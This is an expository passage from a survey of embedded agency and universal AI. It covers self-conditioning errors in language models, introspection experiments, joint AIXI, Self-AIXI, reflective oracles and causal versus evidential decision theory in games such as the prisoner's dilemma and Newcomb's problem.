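Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true world, and $r$ is an upper limit on the odds that an exercise goes to the agent. If a 100-bit program describes the world, $w(\mu)$ is $2^{-100}$ and $C_\mu$ is about 69. If each exercise has only one right answer, then with a fair coin $r = 1$ and the agent will make at most 69 mistakes on average over an infinite series. If the agent has to write 90% of the answers, $r = 9$ and the limit rises to 624. When the world's answers are themselves random, the bound limits how often the agent's probabilities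 can be far from the right ones.

Ortega uses this to show that the agent can learn any computable behaviour from such a series, including reward maximisation. But the guarantee fails if the coin's result is related to the answers or if the agent can predict it. If the page gives only the easy answers, they are poor evidence about the rest. If the agent can tell which answers it will have to write, it may learn one rule for those and another for the printed ones, and no evidence will ever correct the rule for the answers it writes. The true world must also be among the agent's hypotheses, and the agent, like AIXI, is not computable. Ortega adds that the theorem does not guarantee high reward or safety, only that the agent will do what the world would have done in its place.

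### Errors that breed errors

Language models take every word they write as input, and their basic training makes them predict what usually follows a text like the one so far. The theory suggests that mistakes could therefore lead to more mistakes. Suppose that 99% of the writers in the training data get 1% of their sums wrong and the other 1% get half of them wrong. After two wrong sums, a predictor should assign a 96% probability to the writer being one of the careless ones, and should predict that the next sum will be wrong about half the time. That is a good prediction when someone else is doing the sums, but if the predictor is doing them, it will now get about half of them wrong.

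Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, looked for this pattern in a simple task. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn, a model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect at the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best of these, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

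Language models find long texts harder, so Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of length from the effect of errors. They replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. An answer counted as correct if the model had made the right change to the previous total, even when that total was wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell in both these models and smaller ones. Sinha and colleagues call this effect "self-conditioning".

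Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right instead of continuing the text in a typical way. Another explanation they offer is that the models' reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. Deleting old turns helped models without such reasoning, which supports the second explanation, but deletion only works for tasks that don't depend on the distant past. Asking models to check their earlier totals worked less well, partly because they made mistakes while checking.

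The effect may also matter outside the laboratory task. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs by language-model agents and judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on a shopping test and 48% on a test of household tasks in a text world. They caution that whether a step in such tasks is correct is often a matter of opinion.

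Feeding a model its own output is not always harmful. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested Qwen3 models of the same sizes on a counter that the model writes down and reads back at every step. The models succeeded at the counter where they had failed at the running sum, which the paper attributes to the easier step of only adding 1. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that in ordinary conversations, models often answered about as well with much less of the history. They also relied too heavily on their own earlier replies, so errors and quirks of style spread from one reply to the next. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) introduces a way to find the replies responsible by changing one at a time and then replaying the user's messages.

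### Can a model tell which words are its own?

A language model can treat its own words differently from other text only if it can recognise them. Lindsey (2026) tested whether Claude models can do this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but forced the answer to be a random word such as "bread". When Lindsey asked whether the model had meant to say that word, it usually said it was an accident.

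The model might have worked this out by rereading the sentence and seeing that "bread" was a strange reply. To find out whether it also used a record of what it had been about to say, Lindsey repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words. This time, while the model read the sentence, Lindsey added the pattern of internal activity that represents the forced word. The model then claimed more often that it had meant the word, and sometimes made up a reason. As a control, Lindsey added the pattern for a different word. Adding the right pattern after the forced answer had no similar effect. This suggests that the model compares its output with an earlier internal prediction, somewhat as the brain compares what it senses with a copy of its motor command. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Lindsey stresses that abilities of this kind are highly unreliable.

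Later tests also show that the ability exists but is patchy. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9–35% of inserted passages that went against its preferences and never disowned its own writing. Results also depend on how researchers ask. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, added concepts to the internal activity of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it processed an earlier part of its context. The model reported them 0.3% of the time, but 39.9% after reading a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. False alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

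A model may also respond to its own text without being able to report it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain models were about each next word as they read five different models' replies to the same 20 prompts. Every model was most certain when reading its own replies. The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew with size. It was also absent in a model trained only to predict text, but appeared once developers trained that model to act as an assistant. Part of the cause seems to be an internal signal of how surprising the latest word was. A model's own words are less surprising to it, which makes its next predictions more confident.

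It is unclear whether this protects a model from self-delusion or makes the delusion worse. A speaker with a plan can reasonably be more certain of their next word, and G. and Lindsey found that assistant models settle on a topic before they write anything. But being more certain about what to say next is not a reason to believe what one has just said. None of these experiments tested whether a model that recognises a guess as its own also gives it less weight as evidence.

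## Can an agent learn a model that predicts its own actions?

The chatbot in the cheeseburger example had a joint model. Correcting how it updates doesn't show that an agent can have an accurate joint model. The agent's actions depend on the model's predictions, so the model has to predict what the agent will do after consulting it.

### Three things to predict

*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three models of the same interaction. An environment model predicts percepts given any actions the agent might take. An agent model predicts actions given percepts. A joint model predicts both together, as they occur when a particular agent interacts with a particular environment. AIXI has only an environment model.

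The three can differ greatly in size. In Baltieri and colleagues' example, the environment contains a hidden coin. The action Reset tosses the coin again, and Hold leaves it as it is. After either action, the agent gets a reading of the coin, which in this version is right 80% of the time. The agent repeats a fixed routine. It resets, then holds, then holds once more if the reading after the first hold is heads.

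| Model | States needed | What the states record |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Infinitely many | Every belief about the coin that some series of actions could produce |
| Agent | 3 | The place in the routine |
| Joint | 5 | The place in the routine and, where it matters, the belief about the coin |

The environment model must cover an agent that holds forever. If every reading is heads, the probability that the coin shows heads rises from 0.8 to 0.94, then to 0.985, and never stops rising. Each of these beliefs gives a different probability that the next reading will be heads (0.68, 0.76, 0.79), so the model cannot merge any two of them.

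The joint model only has to cover situations that arise when the agent follows its routine. It needs one state before a reset, when the belief about the coin is irrelevant because the coin is about to be tossed. It needs two states before the first hold, when the belief is 0.8 or 0.2, and two before the second, when the belief is 0.94 or 0.5, for a total of five. The counter in the tiger problem also needed only five values, because the agent opened a door as soon as its lead reached two.

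The joint model therefore cannot be used to predict what a third hold in a row would show. It gives that history a probability of zero, so the conditional probability is zero divided by zero. Baltieri and colleagues assign all such cases to an extra "failure" state. They prove that the joint model always determines an environment model restricted in this way. In this example, the restricted model has six states. To compare its routine with a different one, an agent would need the unrestricted model.

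A compact model learned from recordings of an agent may predict those recordings well but describe the agent and its world only as a pair, and so not predict how the world would behave with another agent in it. Baltieri and colleagues make a similar point about probing neural networks. A researcher should ask which of the three models some internal activity belongs to before asking whether it represents a belief state.

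### Why the planner outgrows its hypotheses

The grain of truth condition is harder for a joint model to meet than for AIXI's environment model. AIXI needs only the real environment to be in its hypothesis class. A joint model needs a hypothesis that also produces the agent's own choices, because those choices help generate the history.

The usual theorem that an agent's predictions will converge does not apply to AIXI's predictions of its own actions, because its policy lies outside its class of hypotheses. AIXI's mixture of environments is no harder to compute than the environments in it, since a program can approximate both from below. But AIXI also has to find the best action under that mixture, and no hypothesis in the class can perform that computation.

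AIXI has the same problem, even without a model of itself, when its world contains a second AIXI. Adding the missing policy by hand doesn't solve it. Suppose two agents each have a list of policies that the other might follow. If agent 1's best policy is not on agent 2's list, a designer can add it. But this changes agent 2's beliefs, so agent 2's best policy may change to one that is not on agent 1's list. Adding that policy may then change agent 1's best policy.

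The designer needs a class that already contains the agents that plan over it, and finding one is called the grain-of-truth problem. For agents with joint models, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* requires a class that includes every computable world, every world made by combining such agents with a computable environment, and as little else as possible.

### Joint AIXI

The most direct way to give AIXI a joint model is to apply Solomonoff's predictor $M$ to the whole history, actions included. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the result joint AIXI. They note that researchers had usually assumed this agent would fail, without proving it. Its prediction for the next percept is

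$$\Pr(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t) = \frac{M(h_{<t}\,a_t\,e_t)}{M(h_{<t}\,a_t)}$$

Joint AIXI then plans as AIXI does, but with these probabilities. Because actions are part of the sequence, each action raises the weight of the hypotheses that predicted it.

Wyeth and Hutter test it in a very simple environment, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and the percept is a reward equal to its choice. Ordinary AIXI is certain to learn this rule. The hypothesis "the percept repeats the action" has some prior weight $w$ and gives every correct percept probability 1, so the probability that AIXI assigns to the whole sequence of percepts so far can never fall below $w$. If $w$ is 1/1000, AIXI can give the correct percept probability 1/2 at most nine times, because ten halvings would bring the sequence's probability below 1/1000.

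Joint AIXI has no such lower bound. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequence of actions, the probability it assigns to all the percepts so far, given the actions, falls to zero. The proof uses a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about sequences in which every second bit copies the bit before it. For at least one such sequence, the probability that Solomonoff's predictor assigns to the copied bits does not converge to one.

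The floor is missing because a hypothesis about a joint history must predict the actions as well as the percepts. The weight of "the percept repeats the action" therefore depends on how good the action predictions combined with it are. Suppose one hypothesis treats the actions as coin tosses and always predicts the percept correctly, so it gives each step of the history a probability of 0.5. A second hypothesis predicts each action with probability 0.9 but leaves a 20% chance that the world ends before the percept arrives, so it gives each step a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. After ten steps, the second hypothesis's weight relative to the first has grown by a factor of about 38, although it is worse at predicting percepts.

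This does no lasting harm for most action sequences that anyone could write down. If a program can generate the actions, another program can generate the entire history, so Solomonoff's usual guarantee applies. A sequence that does cause lasting harm must therefore be one that no program can generate.

No one knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose a sequence of actions that it fails to learn to predict. Its policy is outside its hypothesis class, and Wyeth and Hutter found no useful guarantee about which actions it takes, so they treat the actions as if an adversary had chosen them. In this environment the best policy is to choose 1 every time, and a sequence of 1s is easy to compute. Joint AIXI would fail to learn only if it kept choosing 0s in some uncomputable pattern.

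An agent can learn to predict its percepts even when an adversary picks the actions. The probabilities that $M$ gives to the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1, but if the agent rescales them to add up to 1 at each step, its probability for the correct percept converges to 1 in every never-ending deterministic environment in AIXI's class.

This theorem also covers the copying sequence, so the two results together show the source of the original failure. Without rescaling, joint AIXI keeps assigning a substantial probability to there being no next percept at all, rather than coming to expect the wrong one. For example, it might assign 0.7 to the right percept, 0.001 to the wrong one and the remaining 0.299 to neither. Rescaling raises the 0.7 to about 0.999.

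The positive result does not establish how fast the agent learns. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it extends to environments with randomness, but they leave the question open. In their view, the difficulty of proving anything about joint AIXI justifies Hutter's original decision to treat actions as inputs.

### Self-AIXI

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, give the agent two separate models. Self-AIXI has a mixture of environments, $\xi$, which it updates only on percepts, and a mixture of policies, $\zeta$, which it updates only on its own actions. An action is evidence about what kind of agent it is but not about the world, so Self-AIXI avoids self-delusion. It chooses

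$$a_t = \arg\max_a\, Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h_{<t}a)$$

This is the action with the highest expected reward if the agent then behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. AIXI's formula takes a maximum at every future step, while this one takes a maximum only at the present step. The design imitates successful game-playing programs such as MuZero, which search ahead for good moves and train a network to predict what the search will choose.

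An example in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) shows how this works and how it can fail. An agent on one island would like to be on another. It swims well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose arriving is worth 1, drowning 0 and staying put 0.4, and the agent thinks there is a 50% chance it would swim. Jumping in is then worth 0.5, so it jumps. In the water it compares swimming with sinking, and swims. That action enters its history, so $\zeta$ now gives swimming a higher probability, and the next crossing has a higher expected value. As the self-model learns from each improved choice, looking one step ahead gradually achieves what looking many steps ahead would.

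If staying put is worth 0.6 instead, the agent never jumps. It would have swum if it had jumped, but it has no evidence of that and won't get any while it stays on the beach. AIXI would jump, because it takes the maximum over its later actions and so values jumping as if it will choose well afterwards.

Catt and colleagues prove that the expected reward of Self-AIXI converges to that of AIXI, on average over the histories that Self-AIXI produces. One of the theorem's two important assumptions is that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the candidates in $\zeta$, which is called the grain of truth for the self-model. Catt and colleagues do not give a class of policies that meets this assumption.

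The other assumption, "sensible off-policy", rules out cases like the beach. It concerns how much the agent would lose by behaving as $\zeta$ predicts instead of optimally. The average loss after the least favourable next action must be less than $1/\gamma$ times the average loss after the agent's own action, or about 1.11 times when $\gamma = 0.9$. The beach fails this condition because the loss is 0.5 after jumping and, if staying leaves nothing more to decide, 0 after staying.

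Wyeth objects that this condition "essentially assumes the conclusion". Catt and colleagues had conjectured that it would hold except in some exotic classes, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* refutes this with a counterexample built from dogmatic priors. Wyeth tried to replace the condition with a more transparent one, that the agent is nearly certain it will keep choosing by the same rule, but has since marked the proof as broken. The gap is that the agent may undervalue actions it doesn't take, as in the swimmer example. For agents with a grain of truth, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* avoids the condition by letting the agent plan further ahead as time passes, without limit.

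In small experiments, the missing guarantees did not seem to matter much. Catt and colleagues compared computable approximations of the two agents in five environments. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three and equally well in the other two.

### Reflective oracles

The grain of truth problem for the self-model can be solved if the agent may use the right kind of oracle. An oracle is an imaginary device that solves problems no program can solve, such as determining whether any given program will ever stop. An ordinary oracle isn't enough. If the hypotheses are programs with access to one, an agent that plans over them may need a stronger oracle than they have, which would again leave the agent outside its own set of hypotheses.

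In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described an oracle that answers questions about programs that use the same oracle. Each question has the form "Is the probability that program $T$ outputs 1 greater than $p$?" The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than $p$ and no if it is smaller. If the probability equals $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

The oracle avoids paradox because it can answer randomly. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, so the answer is wrong. Always answering no is also wrong, because the program then always outputs 1.

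Suppose the oracle answers yes with probability $y$. The program outputs 1 whenever the answer is no, so it outputs 1 with probability $1-y$. At $y = 0.7$ this probability is 0.3, which is less than 1/2, so the oracle should always have answered no, contradicting $y = 0.7$. The only consistent value is $y = 0.5$, because the program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and in that case the oracle may answer at random. If the program asked about a threshold of 0.3 instead of 1/2, the consistent value would be $y = 0.7$. Fallenstein and co-authors proved that a single oracle can be consistent for all programs.

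An agent can use such an oracle to choose its actions. Suppose that pulling the left lever is worth $V_L$ and pulling the right one $V_R$, both between 0 and 1. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability $(1 + V_L - V_R)/2$ and asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2. If $V_L = 0.60$ and $V_R = 0.62$, the probability is 0.49, so the oracle answers no and the agent pulls the right lever. If the two values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, but both actions are equally good. Exact ties, which were one of the two obstacles to making AIXI limit computable, are therefore not a problem here.

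The agent is now a program with access to the oracle, as are its hypotheses. Its class of hypotheses therefore includes its own policy and worlds that contain other agents like it. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in 2016 that some reflective oracles are limit computable. Wyeth and Hutter point out that an AIXI with such an oracle is therefore easier to approximate than the original has been shown to be. They regard this version's unlimited computing time as its main weakness.

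Another drawback is that the oracle's answers can be partly arbitrary for programs that may run forever without an output. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never finishes. The oracle may answer as if the program's probability of outputting 1 were any number from 0.3 to 0.5. Predictions still converge to the truth in computable worlds, but until then they may depend on numbers unrelated to simplicity or evidence.

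### A prior over whole universes

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses oracles to build the agent that joint AIXI was meant to be. The agent's hypotheses, which the paper calls "universes", are programs that generate the entire history, as are those of Ortega's universal imitator. The mixture of all universes, $\rho$, contains a self-model, $\rho(a \mid h)$, and an environment model, $\rho(e \mid ha)$. Unlike the imitator, the agent updates its belief in each universe on its own actions as well as on its percepts.

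If the real universe, including the agent, is in the class, then with probability 1 the agent's predictions of both its actions and its percepts converge to the true probabilities. This holds even for an agent that ignores its self-model and plans the best actions under the environment model. The self-model learns to predict the planner's actions from the planner's past actions.

The agent also needs predictions about actions it would never take, which the five-state model of the coin could not provide. The framework therefore requires $\rho$ to give every finite history a probability above zero. Including one universe that produces random symbols is enough to meet this requirement. The agent then always gets a prediction, but the convergence theorem does not guarantee that the prediction is correct for an action the agent never takes.

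With a reflective oracle, the class contains the agent's policy and any universe that combines such agents with an environment using the same oracle, as a solution to the grain-of-truth problem requires. The paper also introduces an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. Its oracle answers only questions about the mixture $\rho$ itself, of the form "Is $\rho$'s probability that the next bit is 1 greater than $p$?" Each answer halves the probability's possible range, so ten questions locate it to within about 0.001.

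This definition is circular because $\rho$ averages over universes whose programs consult the oracle, and the oracle's answers depend on $\rho$. The paper proves that at least one consistent solution exists for every suitable prior, though there may be several.

| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Questions are about | Any program that uses the oracle | The mixture $\rho$ |
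| Programs that never finish | The oracle fills in the missing probability arbitrarily | The missing probability stays out of the mixture |
| Questions allowed per output bit | No limit | A number the program fixes in advance |
| Priors | Agents may have different ones | All agents share one |
| Planning | Over an endless future | A finite number of steps, with a small error |

The inductor is closer to Solomonoff's original predictor, and to a trained network that many agents share. Its limit on questions rules out exact planning over an endless future, but the agent can plan further ahead and reduce its error as time passes. The paper proves that a universe containing such agents is still in the class.

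All of these agents have far more computing power than anything inside a physical universe. Lewandowski and colleagues instead study self-prediction in agents that are always smaller than their world. Each agent is a patch of cells in a larger computation. They define an agent's "interactivity", which is high when its future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past experience. They prove that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity, because it has to divide that capacity between behaving in complex ways and predicting what it will do.

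### One model or two?

Self-AIXI's separate models and the single mixture over universes look like rival views of what an agent is. Wyeth observes that with a reflective oracle they are nearly the same. Write $\xi\zeta$ for the probability that Self-AIXI's two mixtures together give to a history, and $\rho$ for the probability that the joint mixture gives to it. Then for every history,

$$\rho \ge c_1\,\xi\zeta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \xi\zeta \ge c_2\,\rho$$

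where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are fixed numbers above zero.

The first inequality holds because a program with the oracle can take its actions from $\zeta$ and its percepts from $\xi$. That program is one of the universes in the joint mixture, and $c_1$ is its prior weight. The second holds because $\rho$ splits into a self-model and an environment model, and with the oracle each is a hypothesis in one of Self-AIXI's mixtures. The constant $c_2$ is the product of their prior weights. Without the oracle this step can fail, because splitting Solomonoff's predictor in two may leave parts that no program can approximate from below. The observation therefore does not fix the problem with joint AIXI.

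Wyeth concludes that the choice between separate models and a joint model is "essentially just an inductive bias". An agent that starts with separate models can approximately learn that it is part of its world, and one that starts with a joint model can learn that it is not.

A constant factor can still be large. If each half of $\rho$ takes 20 bits to describe, $c_2$ is $2^{-40}$, or about one in a trillion. Evidence from a long history outweighs a difference of that size, but the two agents can still disagree almost completely about a single prediction, such as what would follow an action that neither has ever tried. They can also disagree at the start about what a copy of themselves will do, because only the agent with the joint model can treat its own choice as evidence about the copy's.

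## How should an agent decide when it also predicts its own choices?

An agent with a joint model has to settle whether its own choice counts as evidence about what a copy of itself will do. The usual test case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. These are the agent's payoffs:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
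| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

Suppose the other player runs almost the same program as the agent and makes the same choice with probability $p$, whichever choice that is. Under evidential decision theory, an action's value is the payoff the agent should expect once it learns that it has taken that action. Cooperating is then worth $3p$, and defecting is worth $p + 5(1-p) = 5 - 4p$, so the agent cooperates when $p$ exceeds 5/7, or about 0.71. At $p = 0.9$, it expects 2.7 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting.

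Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only the effects of its action, so it treats its choice as an intervention. Its choice can't affect the near-copy, which cooperates with some probability $q$ either way. Cooperating is worth $3q$ and defecting is worth $5q + (1-q) = 1 + 4q$, which is always higher. A causal agent therefore defects even against a perfect copy. Two such copies get 1 each, less than the 3 each that two evidential copies get.

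### Values for a sequence of choices

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, extend both theories to an agent that acts many times. The agent has a joint model $\mu$ that includes a hidden state $s$, which may influence both its actions and its percepts. In the dilemma, $s$ could be the code that the two players share. The agent adds up the utilities $u(e)$ of its percepts until step $m$ and ignores what happens later. After history $h$, action $a$ has one of three values:

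$$V^{\text{cau}}(ha) = \sum_e \mu(e \mid h, do(a))\,\big[u(e) + V^{\text{cau}}(hae)\big]$$

$$V^{\text{aev}}(ha) = \sum_e \mu(e \mid ha)\,\big[u(e) + V^{\text{aev}}(hae)\big]$$

$$V^{\text{pev}}(ha) = \sum_e \mu(e \mid ha, \pi_{\text{later}})\,\big[u(e) + V^{\text{pev}}(hae)\big]$$

These are the causal, action-evidential and policy-evidential values. The value of a history is the value of the action that the agent's policy $\pi$ picks there, and the policy has to pick the best action after every history. The formulas differ only in how the agent predicts the next percept. Writing out the hidden state makes the difference between the first two clear:

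$$\mu(e \mid h, do(a)) = \sum_s \mu(s \mid h)\,\mu(e \mid s, ha) \qquad \mu(e \mid ha) = \sum_s \mu(s \mid ha)\,\mu(e \mid s, ha)$$

The causal agent predicts using the belief about $s$ it held before choosing. The action-evidential agent first updates that belief on the action it is considering. The policy-evidential agent also updates on $\pi_{\text{later}}$, everything its policy would do later.

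Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a parasite that makes people more likely to pet kittens. Suppose half of all people have the parasite, and 80% of infected people and 20% of healthy people would pet a kitten. Petting has a utility of 1 and infection a utility of −10. An evidential agent assigns a probability of 0.8 to being infected if it pets the kitten and 0.2 if it doesn't. It expects −7 from petting and −2 from refusing, so it refuses. A causal agent uses a probability of 0.5 in both cases. It expects −4 from petting and −5 from refusing, so it pets the kitten.

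The two evidential theories lead to different choices when the agent can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. The policy-evidential agent knows from the start that it would refuse a kitten if it met one, takes this as evidence that it is healthy, and skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent draws that conclusion only when it meets a kitten, so it sees the doctor.

Everitt and colleagues argue that a policy-evidential agent usually can't make rain seem less likely by planning to act out of character if it rains. The policy must pick the best action after every history, and the odd action would not be the best one once it was raining. They also prove that causal decision theory has no separate version for whole policies. Because interventions carry no evidence, setting the entire policy by intervention gives the same prediction of the next percept as setting only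 the next action.

They also compare the theories on Newcomb's problem. A clear box holds \$1,000. An opaque box holds a million dollars if a very reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. The agent may take only the opaque box or both boxes. In one variation, it can first pay \$300,000 for a contract that fines it \$2,000 for taking both. In another, it can look inside the opaque box before choosing.

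| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| Newcomb with contract | Doesn't sign, one box | Doesn't sign, one box | Signs, one box |
| Newcomb with a look | Doesn't look, one box | Doesn't look, one box | Indifferent to looking, both boxes |
| Kitten | Refuses | Refuses | Pets |
| Kitten and doctor | Sees doctor, refuses | Skips doctor, refuses | Sees doctor, pets |

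The causal agent signs the contract if it is offered before the prediction, because signing can then affect what the predictor expects. It ends up with about \$700,000, while an evidential agent gets about \$1 million without a contract. But the evidential agent turns down a free look inside the box. After looking, it would also take both boxes, because its choice would no longer be evidence about the contents. If it thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty, it expects about \$501,000 from looking first and almost \$1 million from choosing without looking.

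Everitt and colleagues judge a decision theory by how much utility its agents get. They accept neither causal nor evidential decision theory as final, because causal agents do badly in Newcomb's problem and evidential agents do badly in the kitten problem.

### Equilibria between agents that predict themselves

So far we have taken the agent's value for $p$ as given. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* studies how agents with joint models could form such beliefs, and what behavior they converge to when they play one another. Its agents choose actions using the action-evidential formula.

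In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, no player could do better by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. The only Nash equilibrium of a single-round dilemma is mutual defection. A subjective embedded equilibrium replaces the fixed policies of the others with each agent's own beliefs. It has two conditions:

1. Each agent's policy is the best one according to its own joint model.
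2. Each agent's model gives the true probabilities for the histories that the agent experiences.

Mutual cooperation meets both conditions if each agent believes that the other will make the same choice as it does. Each correctly expects cooperation, and neither ever tests its belief about what would happen if it defected. An agent that is certain to cooperate gives defection a probability of zero, so that belief has to be defined as a limit. Take a series of models that give mutual cooperation a probability of $1-\varepsilon$ and mutual defection a probability of $\varepsilon$, and let $\varepsilon$ shrink to zero. In every one of these models, if one agent defects, so does the other.

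An embedded equilibrium constrains these untested beliefs more tightly. The agents share one distribution over possible universes, which reflects known relations between the agents, such as running the same code. They all use this distribution to work out what would follow from an action they never take. Mutual cooperation between copies can be an embedded equilibrium too.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that agents approximately reach such equilibria in repeated games where they see each other's moves and know their own payoffs. Each agent's model must meet the grain of truth condition and give every finite history positive probability. Then for any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a time after which, with probability above $1-\varepsilon$, the rest of the game is a subjective embedded equilibrium, except that the agents' predictions may be off by up to $\varepsilon$. If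 the agents also share a mixture of universes, their behaviour comes close to an approximate embedded equilibrium.

The theorem doesn't determine whether they will cooperate. In one example, two identical agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and each cares only about the current round. Each assigns a prior probability $\alpha$ to the other being an exact copy, and otherwise treats the other's policy as an independent draw from the same pool. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1, both agents defect for the first four rounds, and a policy drawn from the pool has a 0.1 probability of defecting in all four rounds against a defector. This history has a probability of 0.1 if the agents are copies and 0.01 if they are not, so the odds that they are copies rise from 1:9 to 10:9, a probability of about 0.53. With these payoffs, cooperating is better once that probability exceeds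 one half, so both agents start to cooperate and never stop.

However, if 20% of the pool would defect forever against a defector, the evidence never becomes strong enough for the agents to cooperate unless $\alpha$ exceeds 1/6. A simplicity prior favours a high $\alpha$, because describing two identical agents takes about half as many bits as describing two different ones of similar complexity.

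Agents that model only their environment can also learn to cooperate if one of their hypotheses is that the environment copies their moves. They then falsely believe that cooperating causes the other player to cooperate. Cooperation alone is therefore not enough to tell whether an agent is reasoning evidentially.

The guarantee is much weaker when agents have private percepts and must learn what their rewards are. They still converge to a version of subjective embedded equilibrium that allows their private histories to be correlated. But *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also proves that in any environment, any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. As with dogmatic priors, an agent that expects ruin from every untried action never tries one, so agents can reach equilibrium and still do badly.

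### Do an agent's own actions count as evidence?

Ortega's universal imitator updates its beliefs only on percepts, while the agents just described also update on their actions. To justify this, Ortega considers two programs that predict the same percepts after every action but different actions. If the agent counted its own choices as evidence, it would favour whichever program had predicted them, without having learned anything about how the world responds.

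The game with the prize and the frog seems to support Ortega because the agent mistakenly applies to itself a model of an expert who knows where the prize is. An agent whose hypotheses are about its own choices can discover this mistake. Suppose it thinks it equally likely that its choices match the prize 90% of the time, as a good expert's do, and that they are no better than coin tosses. It first expects to win 70% of the time, which is too high. After ten rounds with five wins, the second hypothesis is about 165 times as probable as the first. The agent now expects to win about half the time, as it would if it treated its choice as an intervention.

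So in that game, the two rules agree once the agent has an accurate model of itself. A language model trained on human writing starts with a model of the writers instead, so Ortega's warning applies to it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives two reasons for choosing evidentially. One is that evidential choice makes new forms of cooperation possible. The other is that today's predictive models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow interventions. Ortega's warning weakens this second reason, because those conditional probabilities may be about somebody other than the agent.

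In the near-copy dilemma, the two rules conflict even when the agent has no mistake about itself left to correct. If it knows from long experience that the near-copy matches its choice 90% of the time, the rules still give different predictions. Ortega's imitator doesn't maximise a payoff, so the update rule alone doesn't determine what the imitator would do. But Ortega describes the rule as the Bayesian counterpart of causal decision theory, and a payoff-maximiser that used it would defect.

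The causal agent of Everitt and colleagues treats the action it is considering as an intervention, but counts its past actions, which are part of the history $h$, as evidence about the hidden state. After petting the kitten, it too would think itself more likely to be infected. Ortega's rule excludes both the considered action and past actions as evidence.

A causal theorist would reply that an agent's choice of action shouldn't change its beliefs about things the action cannot affect. Defecting earns the agent 2 more if the near-copy cooperates and 1 more if the near-copy defects. An agent that cooperates gives up that gain in exchange for good news about the near-copy. Evidential agents end up richer, but on the causal view this shows only that it is an advantage to be the kind of agent that others expect to cooperate. The causal agent accepts that point, which is why it signs the contract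 in Newcomb's problem. The causal view is common among philosophers. In a 2009 survey of them with 931 responses, 31.4% favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one.

The evidential answer is that if the hidden state influences the agent's action, the action is evidence about that state, whether or not it affects the state. This answer is stronger for the near-copy than for the kitten. The near-copy runs almost the same program, so the agent's reasoning is a sample of the near-copy's reasoning. The figures for kittens may describe people who act on impulse, and an agent that calculates expected utilities may not be like them. If it isn't, applying those figures to itself would repeat the mistake of the agent that took itself for the expert.

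The causal theory also needs more information than the evidential one. Everitt and colleagues show that a modeller can move uncertainty from the hidden state to the randomness of the environment without changing the probability of any history. Doing so can change the causal agent's choices but not those of the evidential agents. Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for deciding what belongs in the hidden state.

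When an agent plays against an exact copy of itself, one cannot cooperate while the other defects. Everitt and colleagues point out that their causal graphs omit this connection because it is logical rather than causal. Timeless and updateless decision theory try to include such connections, but neither had an explicit formalisation when Everitt and colleagues wrote in 2015.

### Can the agent count on its later choices?

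An agent that predicts its own actions can use those predictions when it plans. It can choose only its next action and predict the rest, as Self-AIXI does, or it can choose a whole plan, taking the best action at every future step. Wyeth considers the first approach more natural for such an agent, since it is uncertain what it will do later.

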